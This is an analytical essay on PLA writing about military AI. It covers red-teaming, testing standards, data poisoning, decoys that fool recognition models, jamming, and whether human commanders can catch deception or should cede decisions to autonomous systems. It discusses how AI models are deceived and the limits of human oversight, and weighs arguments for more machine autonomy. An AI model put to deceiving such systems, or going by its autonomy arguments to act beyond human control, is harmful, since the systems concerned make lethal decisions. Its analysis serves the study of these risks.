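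A red team tries to defeat its own side's system as an enemy would, to find attacks that the engineers did not think of. In PLA exercises, the Blue Force plays this part. RealAI's RealSafe can automate some of this work, while Qi'anxin, a Beijing cybersecurity company, works on protecting the networks and software around a model. A human team might think of bribing a labeller or hanging a net over a gun barrel, but neither kind of tool will find such attacks. The companies' marketing cannot show that the PLA uses their products. The PLA's purchase requests are better evidence of that.

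The main drawback of red-teaming may be political. A successful red team embarrasses the people who built or bought the system, and Lim cites another analyst, Rob Pierce, who predicts that officers who fear visible failure will script the exercises. The team's report is also dangerous, because anyone who steals it could learn from it how to defeat the system.

### Testing standards

A standard would make such attacks, now occasional, a required test before an algorithm enters service. Zeng and Zheng complain that current tests use weak interference under ideal laboratory conditions. They would test algorithms in simulations, in exercises and on real equipment, routinely including difficult terrain, bad weather and electromagnetic interference. Testers would deliberately cut communications, introduce equipment faults and add camouflage, and would judge a model by how it performs under these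 contested conditions instead of by a fixed score.

This would catch many models that work only in the laboratory. Zeng and Zheng also state that military algorithms must have "zero tolerance" for error, and no test can establish that. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Five conditions, such as weather and jamming, at four levels each give 1,024 combinations, and testing all of them this thoroughly would take about three million attempts. A simulator could perhaps run that many, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulator is.

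These numbers are also valid only if failures occur at random. An enemy searches for the combination that works and then uses it repeatedly, so 3,000 successes under typical conditions are weak evidence that a system will withstand a well-chosen attack.

Some authors in the CSET survey wanted everyone to test AI-enabled missiles on standard datasets. This would let the military compare suppliers fairly, but suppliers would soon adjust their models to the known examples. *PLA Daily* articles in Lim's collection already warn of models with "high score, low ability". The military could keep part of the dataset secret and replace it regularly, but it would have to keep collecting new examples, and it has few to begin with.

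Zeng and Zheng want fewer approvals for routine adjustments, so that engineers can quickly correct the faults that units find. But a model's old test results may no longer apply after it is adjusted. They also recommend running large models at the rear and smaller, compressed versions at the front. Compression discards some of the detail in the weights, so the smaller version may fail adversarial tests that the large model passed. Each version needs its own tests, which engineers will be tempted to skip in a war.

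### Protecting the network and the people who use it

Several Chinese authors recommend "zero trust" networks, in which no user or machine gets access just because it is already inside. The network checks who sent each request and whether the sender may have the data, so an intruder who takes over one computer can't easily reach the training files on another. But the checks take time and may require a connection to a central server, which a jammed unit doesn't have. Zero trust also can't stop an authorised person from entering false data, or an enemy from placing a decoy in front of a camera.

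Common standards also carry a risk. Zeng and Zheng want to develop an algorithm once and connect it to any compatible system, which is a sensible response to the "scattered and chaotic" development that others described. But if every command post uses the same software, an attack that works on one may work on all. Separately developed systems gave some protection because an enemy had to study each one.

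Much of the advice in *PLA Daily* is about people. Zhang Yuqing 张雨晴 (2026) named data pollution, deepfakes and AI-generated rumours among the new problems in a 14 September commentary, *筑牢智能时代的网络安全防线* (building strong network defences for the intelligent age). Zhang's remedies were mostly education, awareness and obedience to existing rules. Zhang criticised soldiers who think that network security only means not leaking secrets, or that it is a job for specialists, and warned that AI can combine trivial pieces of information into something sensitive.

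He 何 and Chen 陈 (2026), in *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* (don't let the "AI helper" become a leak), describe a case in the People's Armed Police in Guangxi. A soldier who wanted to improve his fitness was about to type his unit's training requirements, assessment rules and his own weak points into a commercial chatbot. A platoon leader stopped him, because someone could put the questions together and work out how hard the unit trained and what standards it had to meet. The soldier could keep the app and ask it how to breathe on a five-kilometre run, but he could not describe the armed cross-country test. The unit later issued cards listing ten things to consider before using AI and ten to check before entering anything.

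A card costs almost nothing and may well prevent careless leaks that would help an enemy imitate or predict the unit. But it depends on each soldier remembering it every time, and it doesn't protect against wrong answers that result from someone poisoning the documents the chatbot draws on.

### Fallback modes

A system needs a safer way to keep operating when its other defences fail. In Zhu Baiyan's anti-jamming drill, the command data system switched to a backup band and alerted staff at their workstations. Its developers had planned the security measures with the system from the start, which is usually cheaper than adding them later. The army still has to pay for the spare band and for equipment it does not need on most days.

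This kind of fallback responds to a loss of signal, so false reports sent over a working link would not trigger it. Engineers could add an alarm for unusual data, such as a sudden tripling in the number of detected guns. But an alarm sensitive enough to catch careful deception will also go off in real battles, which are full of unusual data. An enemy who knows about the alarm can use a few dozen cheap decoys to set it off and force the whole headquarters into its slower mode.

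The last fallback is to work without the system. Zhu describes a mountain exercise from the time when headquarters had to work this way. Hidden enemy guns pinned down an assault group while a staff officer shouted himself hoarse into the radio and messengers ran back and forth with documents. By the time the staff had gathered information on the weather, the available firepower and the positions of neighbouring units, the opportunity had passed. A headquarters that has worked from screens for several years will probably do worse without them than the old one did, unless it regularly practises with the screens off.

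Conti counts such a retreat as a success for the attacker, because an enemy that no longer trusts its targeting software may have to return to slower human decisions. Chinese writers tend more to treat human judgement as a safeguard. They want commanders who can overrule a machine, and a *PLA Daily* essay of 3 December 2026 on command skill calls human wisdom irreplaceable in wartime decisions. But a commander needs some information from outside the machine to have a good reason to overrule it.

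## The argument that deception requires human command

Chinese officers often conclude from weaknesses like these that a human commander must keep the final decision. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Enemies will try to deceive the PLA's AI.
2. The AI cannot reliably detect the deception.
3. A trained commander sometimes can.
4. The commander must therefore have the final say.

The attacks and faults that Chinese authors describe make it plausible that enemies will try to deceive military AI and that the AI will sometimes fail to detect it. The argument for human command also depends on commanders being able to see through tricks that fool machines, and there is far less evidence for that.

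### What the authors state and what they assume

The PLA Daily article of 7 May 2020 listed break-ins and toxic data under "reliability risk". It listed the danger that human supervision might weaken or disappear separately, under "autonomy risk", and warned there that fast automated decisions would tempt each side to strike first and that a misjudgement could be devastating. This passage does not mention deception, so the writer raised both concerns but did not connect them to argue that deception requires human command.

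*透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (a look at uncertainty in intelligentized command), a *PLA Daily* essay of 5 November 2026, helps explain why deception is hard to notice. AI has made the battlefield look more transparent, but the writer believes that uncertainty remains in every link of the chain of command and is only better hidden. An officer who sees a blank area on a paper map knows that nobody has scouted it. If software fills that area with its best guess, the screen may look the same whether the guess is right or wrong.

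Zhu Yelei 朱烨雷 and Cai Chao 蔡超 (2026), in *辩证看待精确指挥* (a dialectical view of precise command), also warn that huge volumes of information and fierce opposition can create new kinds of fog of war. But they advise commanders to practise deciding firmly on incomplete information, because opportunities pass while a staff waits for a clear picture. An officer who suspects a trick, however, may need to wait.

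Sun Ailong 孙爱龙 and Li Chaofan 李超凡 (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* (embracing intelligence while keeping it under control), a *PLA Daily* essay of 8 December. They write that deepfakes, polluted data and deceived algorithms keep appearing, and that the fog of war has grown thicker. A constantly updated picture of the battlefield can convince commanders that they have a "God's-eye view", and they may then misjudge the situation because their information is partial or false. Some commanders come to depend on the software without noticing, and even hand it life-and-death decisions.

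To counter deception, however, Sun and Li say commanders should compare related reports, group them by similarity and stay sceptical. They call the human the last and most important "gate" only in the next passage, on choosing a plan, and for different reasons. A machine can do things right, they write, but choosing the right things to do takes experience, intuition and a sense of responsibility. So even this essay does not base the commander's final authority on the risk of deception, which it treats as a reason to check reports.

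Software can also check reports by comparing and grouping them, usually faster than people can, and a second model trained on different data might catch what the first one missed. An author who argues that the need for checking requires human command therefore has to show that people would notice things no available machine would.

In *Application progress of artificial intelligence in military confrontation*, a 2020 Chinese engineering review, Zhang, Shi and colleagues list enemy attack and interference among the problems of military AI. They state explicitly that machines will misjudge new situations, whereas people can quickly assess and handle them. The passage cites no experiment comparing machines with people.

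Their design for keeping a human in the loop also shows how the argument can go wrong in practice. The machine first assesses whether it can handle a situation alone. If it can't, it refers the case to a person, whose decision is added to the machine's store of knowledge so that it can handle similar cases by itself. But a successful deception often leaves the machine confident in its assessment, so it would not refer the case, and the person would have no chance to catch the error. Each decision a person makes also leaves fewer cases for people to review.

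### Whether commanders see what machines miss

*作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (how command skill can meet the challenge of algorithms), published in *PLA Daily* on 3 December 2026, calls human wisdom irreplaceable and divides the work between people and algorithms by ability. Algorithms are good at fast calculation, recognising patterns and processing masses of information, while people understand complicated situations, grasp the nature of war, make value judgements and bear ultimate responsibility. According to the Indian magazine The Week (2025), an earlier *PLA Daily* article, from New Year's Eve 2024, called human autonomy and creativity indispensable and said AI should strengthen commanders without replacing them.

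Spotting a fake is a different skill from any of these. A commander creative enough to plan an unexpected flanking march might still mistake an inflatable tank for a real one. Rommel and Pang Juan, the two victims in Xu and Shi's essay on data deception, were experienced commanders, and their mistakes did not come from a machine.

How well a person can recognize deception depends on the attack. The Chinese argument for human command is strong for adversarial examples, if the commander sees the original picture and not just a label on a map. It is much weaker for good decoys and for false reports that software has already mixed into a summary.

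Rand Waltzman, a former manager of AI programmes at the American defence research agency DARPA, gives a hypothetical example in *Defense Dossier* (Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues, 2024). A swarm of small drones emits radar signals that imitate incoming missiles. An automated defence system fires its interceptors at the drones, and a real missile gets through. Waltzman concludes that such systems need robust validation and human oversight. But an officer watching the same radar would see the same false missiles. To avoid the same mistake, the officer would need other information, perhaps from a camera or a satellite that had detected no launches, and would have to hold fire while the screen showed missiles approaching the base.

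*PLA Daily* has also published doubts about commanders' instincts. A 2021 essay called decisions based on experience alone "dull and slow" when there is so much data.

Sun and Li say that if the system's orders conflict logically with the operational plan, the commander should intervene at once and take back the authority to decide. This rule is easy to apply and would catch some gross errors. However, a skilled deceiver tries to confirm what the enemy already expects, so the false data would agree with the plan and the commander would not intervene. If the plan itself rests on a deception and the system's sensors pick up the truth, a commander who follows the rule will overrule the system when it is right.

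### When a veto reduces mistakes

Even a commander who catches most deceptions can make things worse by rejecting good advice. Suppose software recommends strikes, and a share *d* of its recommendations are wrong because the target is a decoy or a civilian vehicle. The commander blocks a share *h* of the wrong strikes but also a share *f* of the right ones. After this review, the share of recommendations that end in a mistake is

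d(1 − h) + (1 − d)f.

A commander who blocks 60 per cent of wrong strikes and 10 per cent of right ones would reduce mistakes only if more than about one recommendation in seven is wrong. If 5 in every 100 are wrong, the commander prevents 3 bad strikes but also stops 9.5 good ones on average, so mistakes rise from 5 to 11.5. If enemy deception has made 40 in every 100 wrong, the commander prevents 24 bad strikes and stops 6 good ones, so mistakes fall from 40 to 22.

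The calculation supports part of the Chinese argument, because a human check becomes more valuable as the enemy deceives the software more often. It also shows that the check can do harm in quiet periods, when the software is mostly right, unless the commander is good at recognising sound advice.

But some mistakes are worse than others. With 5 wrong recommendations in 100, the veto prevents 3 bad strikes but causes 9.5 missed opportunities, so it is still worthwhile if a bad strike does more than about three times as much harm as a missed opportunity. A missile fired at a bus full of civilians certainly does that much harm, though a shell wasted on a rubber gun may not.

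In 2024, Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice-president of the Academy of Military Sciences, urged tight limits on AI in war and insisted that people keep authority over life-and-death decisions, according to Defense One. This demand is narrower than giving a commander every final decision, because it would not cover the choice of a supply route or a radio frequency. It is also based on the stakes of a decision, not the risk of deception, so it would apply even if no enemy tried to fool the software. It is one general's opinion and does not bind any unit.

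### Practising how to overrule a machine

According to Defense One, an April 2025 article in *PLA Daily* recommended training commanders to judge when to trust AI and when to overrule it. The article warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and can amplify the biases in an AI's training data. Simulations would include deception scenarios, and operators would practise spotting and overriding bad advice in war games with people and machines.

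A later commentary added the idea of "cognitive consistency" between operator and tool. It describes war games that include the enemy's behaviour and quickly produce possible courses of action. In these games, instructors can see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm, and the officer has to explain why.

This is the soundest Chinese version of the argument because it treats spotting deception as a skill officers have to learn rather than one that comes with rank. The explanations are an important part of it. An officer who rejects every recommendation will catch all the bad ones, so an instructor who counted only those successes would give that officer full marks. To measure judgement, the instructor also has to count how often the officer rejects good recommendations.

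The mix of good and bad advice in the exercises matters too. Suppose some warning sign, such as guns that never move, appears in 60 per cent of cases where the advice is bad and in 10 per cent of cases where it is good. If half of all the advice in training is bad, the sign means an 86 per cent chance that the machine is wrong, and officers learn to overrule whenever they see it. If only 5 per cent of the advice is bad in real operations, the same sign means a chance of

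(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125,

or 24 per cent. Officers who follow their training will then be wrong about three times out of four. Instructors have a practical reason to include too many deceptions, since an exercise in which the machine is right 19 times out of 20 takes up a lot of time for very little practice. They could reduce the problem by telling officers how common the deceptions are in each exercise and varying the number.

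"Cognitive consistency" can also make commanders less useful as a check on a tool, because they catch its errors mainly when their judgment differs from its output. Officers need to understand how the tool produces its recommendations, but if they learn to interpret the battlefield the same way, they will probably make the same mistakes.

FPRI (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, points out that China's AI-driven simulations lack the unpredictability and chaos of real combat. This kind of training is difficult because somebody has to invent the deceptions. Officers may learn to recognise their instructors' favourite tricks, but a real enemy will look for others. A Blue Force free to invent its own deceptions would help, as would a rule against telling the trainees' superiors its plans in advance.

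Defense One reports that PLA leaders are already drilling their teams to notice when their own machines are wrong, but it names no unit that has played a war game of this kind and gives no scores. Without scores, readers cannot tell whether the training helps officers catch a larger share of bad advice or only makes them more suspicious of all advice.

### Counting the promises in *PLA Daily*

Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, measured how often the newspaper *PLA Daily* promises that a human will stay in charge. From more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, Lim selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim searched the full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, and neither a person nor a trained classifier sorted the articles individually. An article counted as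 affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human, in words such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

Articles affirming the commander's final authority rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. Lim concludes that as the paper publishes more about intelligent warfare, it also publishes more articles insisting that a human have the final say.

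Most of this increase comes from the growth in writing about AI. Dividing one count by the other gives the share:

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 |
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 |
| First count as a share of the second | 4.7% | 6.1% |

The share grew by about 30 per cent, much less than the 3.4-fold rise in the number of such articles. Another 14 in 2018 would have made the two years' shares equal. The percentages are also approximate, because the two counts came from separate keyword rules and some of the 153 articles may not be among the 2,513.

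A better comparison would be with articles that link AI to command, since an article about a new drone engine wouldn't need to mention who makes decisions. Lim says the number of these articles roughly tripled. If it exactly tripled, the share affirming human authority rose by only about 13 per cent, and since the tripling is approximate, the share may hardly have changed. The paper has therefore affirmed human authority at about the same rate while writing far more about AI. This is still informative, because growing enthusiasm for the technology could have made such affirmations less common.

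Keyword counts can also mislead. An article might count as a Chinese affirmation of keeping a human in the loop even if it only describes American rules or uses the phrase to argue for moving beyond the idea. An article that defends the commander's authority in unusual words may not count at all, and a stock phrase adds to the total each time one officer copies it from another. Lim accepts that the numbers show how often the paper frames an issue in certain ways and are not a close reading of each article.

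The newspaper's official status also limits what its articles can show. Nothing appears in it without institutional approval, so Lim treats the articles as evidence of what the institution is committed to saying, not of what officers privately believe. Many of the authors also have a stake in the conclusion because, as Lim notes, defending the commander's powers is a way to defend the standing of professional officers against both algorithms and political rivals.

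### Deception, responsibility and the Party

Chinese texts give three reasons for human authority, often within a few lines of each other. The first is that an enemy can deceive the machine. The second is that someone must answer for what happens in a war. The third is the principle that "the Party commands the gun", meaning that the armed forces obey the Communist Party and not their own generals.

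Lim found that *PLA Daily* defends human command mainly by appealing to responsibility. A 2025 article argued that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Articles defending human command used the language of the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command more than 20 times as often as the language of Party control. Lim warns that this ratio measures wording, not purpose, since an argument about professional duty can also serve a political end. The count also doesn't separate arguments about deception from arguments about responsibility, because both count as battlefield language.

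Responsibility is a weightier reason for human command than deception in this writing. If engineers built a model that no enemy could fool, the argument from deception would no longer apply, but somebody would still have to answer for an attack on a hospital. NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the American National Defense University, reports that some PLA authors say *current* AI cannot completely replace humans, and that some expect AI to take on decisions in phases. In the first phase, it would only improve human decisions, for example by letting a commander ask a language model about similar wars in history. On this view, human authority may last only until the technology's faults are fixed.

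The argument from responsibility has its own weakness, which deception makes worse. A commander who approves a strike because of falsified reports is formally responsible but may have had no realistic way to discover the truth. If this happens often, the army can assign blame but is no better protected against mistakes. The argument from responsibility therefore depends on the same assumption as the argument from deception, that the commander has the information, skill and time to disagree with the machine.

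Published arguments for human command cite Party control less often than other reasons, but it probably sets the outer limits on autonomy. Sun and Li, for instance, warn that units acting on their own could cross political "bottom lines" by pursuing damage too aggressively. They still allow such units to act, and want commanders to intervene only moderately, in the main actions, at key points and when a unit reaches a set threshold.

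However, the principle of Party control is a weaker argument for human command than it seems. In the same *Defense Dossier*, Larry Wortzel, a retired American colonel and former military attaché in China, explains that PLA commanders make decisions jointly with political commissars, officers who represent the Party in each unit. Commanders are afraid to act before the commissar approves, which slows them down and can paralyse them. A Party leader who wants orders obeyed quickly might well prefer a machine to two officers who have to agree.

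*China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, an article on the news site EurAsian Times, describes a Chinese research paper of May 2024 about an AI that plays the supreme commander in large computer war games at a military university in Shijiazhuang. The researchers invoke the principle that the Party commands the gun, which keeps the AI from holding this authority outside the games. They still had a reason to build a machine that can imitate a commander, because too few human commanders were available to take part.

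### The commanders the Party has removed

Lim's strongest objection to the human-command argument is that the PLA is short of experienced commanders at the top. On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. In Lim's account, they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August, five of the six officers Xi had appointed to the Commission in 2022 were gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field. According to an estimate Lim cites, barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders and nearly half had interim ones.

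The newspaper was calling experienced commanders irreplaceable while the leadership was removing them. In Lim's reading, the purges and the turn to AI both result from Xi's doubts about the officers' competence and loyalty, which he hopes machines can make up for. Lim draws on a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and Cole McFaul, who suggested that China's leaders may look to decision support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

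This theory has some independent support. Wortzel reports that Xi has complained since 2012 that PLA generals could not make decisions and did not understand the modern battlefield. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reasons that if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership could seek AI-enabled command to overcome possible disloyalty. But Xi's complaint does not show why the PLA buys software, and NBR describes only a possibility. Even if the leadership trusted every officer, it would have reason to want AI because of the amount of data staffs now have to read and because rival armies are adopting the technology. Lim also found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with machines, but this is weak evidence against the theory, since the newspaper could hardly announce that Xi distrusts the officer corps.

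In one respect, the loss of experience weakens the argument less than Lim suggests. Most of the people who will review a machine's target list are much more junior than the men Xi removed from the Commission, and nobody learned to recognise poisoned data in China's last war. For this skill, the training proposed in April 2025 may matter more than the experience the PLA has lost. Officers close to the fighting may also know things their superiors do not. Wortzel cites Chen Yanbiao, a Chinese military scholar, on the Liaoning-Shenyang campaign of 1948, in which senior leaders did not fully grasp what was happening but their subordinates knew to charge towards the gunfire.

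The damage to junior officers is more likely to come through fear of punishment. Suppose an officer expects three times as much punishment for failing after overruling the system as for failing after following it. The officer then minimizes expected punishment by overruling only when at least 75 per cent sure that the advice is wrong. If 30 per cent of the advice is bad and the officer sees the warning sign from the training example, the chance that the machine is wrong is 72 per cent. The officer should overrule, and has the skill to know it, but has a personal reason to let the strike go ahead. If both kinds of failure brought equal punishment, the threshold would be 50 per cent and the officer would stop the strike.

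The PLA could test for this in exercises by comparing how often officers overrule the machine when only an instructor sees the result and when their superiors see it too. A large difference would mean officers recognise bad advice but are afraid to reject it. More deception scenarios would not fix that; the leadership would have to protect officers who overrule a machine in good faith and are wrong. Lim's evidence suggests this is unlikely while the purges continue. In the meantime, the commander's final say protects the PLA from deception much less than its newspaper claims.

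## The argument that speed and jamming require more autonomy

A commander can check a machine's advice only with enough time and a working link to the machine. Chinese officers who want more autonomy argue that an enemy will take away one or the other. On tempo, they say that the side with the slower observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop loses, so people must leave the parts of the loop that run faster than they can think. On severed links, they say that an enemy will jam the link or destroy whoever controls the machines, so the machines must be able to carry on alone.

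The arguments from speed and from jamming apply to different machines. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has only seconds to fire, but its crew is a few metres away and controls it through a cable that nobody can jam. An underwater vehicle on a month's patrol can take an hour over a decision, but it cannot contact an operator. Evidence that a machine must act quickly is therefore not evidence that it must act independently, or the reverse.

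### From three days to near real time

Li Shihua 李诗华, Zhang Zhichang 张志昌 and Cao Xinhu 曹新虎 quantified the tempo argument by listing the length of the OODA loop in five wars, in a *PLA Daily* essay of 18 May 2021 carried by the military's news site, 中国军网 (2021). The last column of the table below compares each figure with the one before it.

| War | Length of the loop | Times shorter than before |
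|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | About 3 days | |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours | 24 |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | 9.5 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | 1.9 |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time | |

They concluded that war was entering an age of "instant kills" (秒杀), but they gave no source for the figures and did not define the loop. It could run from the first sighting of a target to a bomb landing, from a commander's question to an order, or from one day's plan to the next. An air staff needs about three days to plan a day's missions, while ten minutes is closer to the time it takes to hit a single target a sensor has just found. If the figures come from these two activities, they compare the time needed to plan a day's missions with the time needed to strike one target. Pilots in 1991 also attacked vehicles within minutes of seeing them, and staffs in 2003 still spent days on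 their plans.

The figure for 2020 has a different problem, because the fastest loop in the series still had people in it. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the same drone could find a target and hit it, which removed the handover between units. But a crew on the ground flew the best-known drone of that war, the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, and decided when to fire.

Another article on the same newspaper page casts doubt on how much the Kosovo figure matters. Lu Feng 陆锋 and Liu Zhichao 刘志超 wrote that the Yugoslav army hid in mountains and forests and kept more than 80 per cent of its fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. They gave no source either, but if they are roughly right, a three-hour loop was of little use against an army NATO could not find. They advised units to use decoys and camouflage, and to scatter after each attack before the enemy could complete one loop. Units can do this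 against a three-hour loop without AI, for example by moving a battery every two hours.

### How much time people take up

Removing people from a loop saves only the time they were using. Suppose a strike takes ten minutes: three to confirm the target's position, two for an officer's approval and five for the missile's flight. Removing the officer would cut it to eight minutes. In missile defence, a crew might use eight of the twelve seconds between detection and launch, so removing them would cut the loop to four seconds. Speed is a much stronger argument for autonomy in the missile defence case than in the strike, although both could appear in an essay as examples of a shrinking loop.

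A small advantage in speed can also be decisive. If two ships sight each other at the same moment, and one needs 12 seconds to fire and the other 10, the second ship always fires first. Cutting its time to 1 second would add little to its advantage until the opponent got below 10. Each side therefore has a reason to become slightly faster than the other, and both may end up with less human control than either wanted. This reasoning doesn't depend on the figures from the five wars, and it is probably the best argument for automating the fast parts of the loop. But it applies to duels, not to attacks on fixed targets such as bridges, which will still be there after a ten-minute discussion.

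Li, Zhang and Cao did not themselves conclude that people should leave the loop. Their essay lists dangers, including that AI has blind spots nobody can predict, so the more autonomous a machine is, the greater the potential risk. They added that if much of a war took place between unmanned systems, the risks would be impossible to estimate and hard to control. They also expected intelligentized warfare to produce its own countermeasures, including "data decoy warfare" (数据诱骗战) and "algorithm countering warfare" (算法制衡战). But they discussed deception under a separate heading from the shrinking loop and did not explain how a commander with seconds to decide would notice a data decoy.

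### From people in the loop to data in the loop

An earlier *PLA Daily* essay, *打造未来作战优势链路* (building the chain of advantage for future operations), published on 11 February 2020, described the change in the loop more boldly. Li Wei 李伟 and Zhao Zipeng 赵子鹏 (2020) called informatized warfare a war with "people in the loop" and intelligentized warfare a war with "data in the loop". They wrote that the first contest in intelligentized warfare would be over control of the data.

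Li and Zhao's plan mostly takes people out of observing and orienting, although the slogan sounds like a call to remove them altogether. They wanted machines to take over cleaning data, searching for information and recognising patterns, with people as assistants. For decisions, they described algorithms that help a commander and grow from "childish" to mature through training. Weapons would receive their routes and strike plans before launch or in flight, then recognise the target and correct their own aim.

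Deception corrupts those stages. If an army automates them and keeps a human decision at the end, the commander retains authority but loses much of the information, such as the original pictures, needed to use it effectively against a deceiver. Li and Zhao did not discuss this problem.

They wanted to trap the enemy in an endless loop of observing and orienting, and doubt is a good way to do that. An enemy who suspects that half the guns on the screen are rubber decoys must either take time to keep checking or waste ammunition on them. Deception thus forces an opponent to choose between speed and accuracy, and the PLA would face the same choice against an enemy with decoys of its own.

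### Carrying on after a strike on headquarters

The severed-link argument starts from the loss of a controller. Zhang Guangshan 张光山 and Meng Guangteng 孟广腾 (2026) developed part of it in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (understanding how intelligentized war changes cognition), a *PLA Daily* article of 24 November. They described individual soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command centres as nodes that can each observe, judge threats and contribute their conclusions to the whole, so that a "group of the wise" replaces the "central brain". They argued that if an enemy strike disables a command post, the other nodes can still maintain a basic cycle of observation and judgement.

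However, Zhang and Meng wrote that the nodes would do this by connecting with each other and sharing information. Their design addresses the loss of a headquarters to a missile, but not jamming that cuts the links between the surviving nodes.

Those links matter for accuracy as well as coordination. Suppose five drones look at the same object, and each identifies it correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and they can compare results, a majority vote is right about 94 per cent of the time. A jammer that isolates the drones brings accuracy back down to 80 per cent without deceiving any of them.

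A drone that has lost contact with its controller can fly home or continue alone. In the earlier decoy example, recognition software put 9 real guns and 20 decoys on a target list. Suppose an operator checks each picture and removes 60 per cent of the decoys and 10 per cent of the guns. That leaves about 8 of each, so ten strikes should hit about 5 guns. If jamming cuts off the operator, the drones will hit no guns if they fly home, but ten strikes chosen at random from the full list should hit about 3.

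When cheap drones lose their link over a battlefield with no civilians, hitting three guns is clearly better than hitting none, so the argument for autonomy holds. If the software has also listed one bus as a target, the ten strikes have a one-in-three chance of hitting it, and it may be better for the drones to fly home.

An enemy gains by combining decoys with jamming, because jamming cuts off the operator who could help the software tell decoys from real targets. If the enemy knows that drones attack on their own when they lose contact, it can set out most of its decoys in one valley and switch on its jammers there. A test over the whole battlefield might show that 20 per cent of the software's targets are decoys, while the figure is 60 per cent in the jammed valley, where the drones have no operator to check their targets.

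Another response to severed links is to delegate decisions to people. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* reports that the PLA considers it important for front-line commanders to be able to plan their own measures under higher-level objectives instead of simply following orders. A captain who has lost contact with headquarters can still look at a suspicious gun through binoculars. Delegation works for a company or a ship but doesn't help a drone 50 kilometres behind enemy lines, though it may help the people who launched the drone decide whether to send another.

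### The race to adopt AI

Some of the writing that favours speed is about how quickly armies develop intelligentized capabilities, rather than how quickly they act in combat. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (striving to be first on the track of intelligentization), Zhang Xicheng 张西成 (2026) wrote on 25 November that preparing for intelligentized war was both a compulsory exam question and a quiz question that contestants race to answer first. Zhang argued that failing to answer was the greatest risk, and that an army that fell a step behind in unmanned combat, intelligent sensing or quantum information would find it hard to catch up. Another *PLA Daily* essay, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (grasping the timing and momentum of military intelligentization), opened in October with a remark by Friedrich Engels that technical advances change how armies fight almost by force, and often against the will of their commanders.

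An army can adopt a technology early without using it to make decisions faster. It could be the first to give every battalion a recognition model and still require an officer to look at every picture. Zhang Xicheng's exam question gives a reason to buy, train and experiment, but not to shorten the time for review, and Zhang does not mention deception in the article. Zhang does insist that weapons kept in laboratories and on display stands must be proven against opposition. Such tests could reveal that decoys easily fool a model, if the opposing side used them.

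Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, made a similar call on 30 July 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body below its Standing Committee. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for developing the network information system, to gradually establish an "intelligent military system". He also asked for rigorous combat-oriented tests and evaluation, and for stronger Party leadership over the armed forces.

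Xi's wording became stronger in foreign coverage. The Star's *Xi urges military to step up use of unmanned, AI technologies* (2026) says he called for "autonomous" technologies. The Malaysian newspaper credits Xinhua, but the article has the same headline as Bloomberg's story of 31 July and cites a Bloomberg analysis. The Chinese readout uses 无人, "unmanned", next to 智能, "intelligent". An unmanned aircraft can have a pilot on the ground who controls every movement, so the Chinese phrase covers remote-controlled drones as well as machines that choose their own targets. Neither of Xinhua's versions mentions taking people out of the loop. Xi's speech carries more political weight than any newspaper essay, and it shows that the leadership wants more of these machines, but not how much the machines should decide.

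### Zhu Xiaoqian on real-time decisions

Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, went further in a 2026 article in *China Military Science*. Zhu wanted the PLA to collect huge amounts of battlefield data, analyze it to show the situation as it develops, and let algorithms produce the best plans. AI would automate decisions in real time.

This account comes from Bloomberg through the Ukrainian site Internetua, whose *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026) (Chinese military theorists outline AI's role in future wars) names Bloomberg as its source. A longer Internetua version, published the next day, keeps links to Bloomberg's other stories. The two versions agree about automating decisions, which is good evidence of what Bloomberg wrote. They are weaker evidence of Zhu's original Chinese wording, because the sentence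 has been translated twice, and a phrase for software that *supports* real-time decisions could easily have become one for software that makes them.

Even if the translation is exact, it doesn't specify which decisions Zhu meant. Many navies already automate the choice of interceptor for an incoming missile, but automating the choice of which city to attack would be radical. Zhu also wanted the PLA to work with machines to stay ahead of an opponent in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare, which suggests a partnership. In another article in the same journal, scholars at Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology recommended strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

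A major general who heads a military university is a more senior advocate than most newspaper essayists, but the journal published an article for each position.

Bloomberg reports that Zhu expects cognitive warfare to become the basis of advanced combat power. An opponent fighting that way would try to corrupt the PLA's picture of events, and a system that gathers huge amounts of data and acts on it immediately would give the opponent many points to attack. Bloomberg mentions no safeguards against this, but a news story has little room for technical detail, so Zhu may have discussed them.

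### Software that filters deception, and machines that agree

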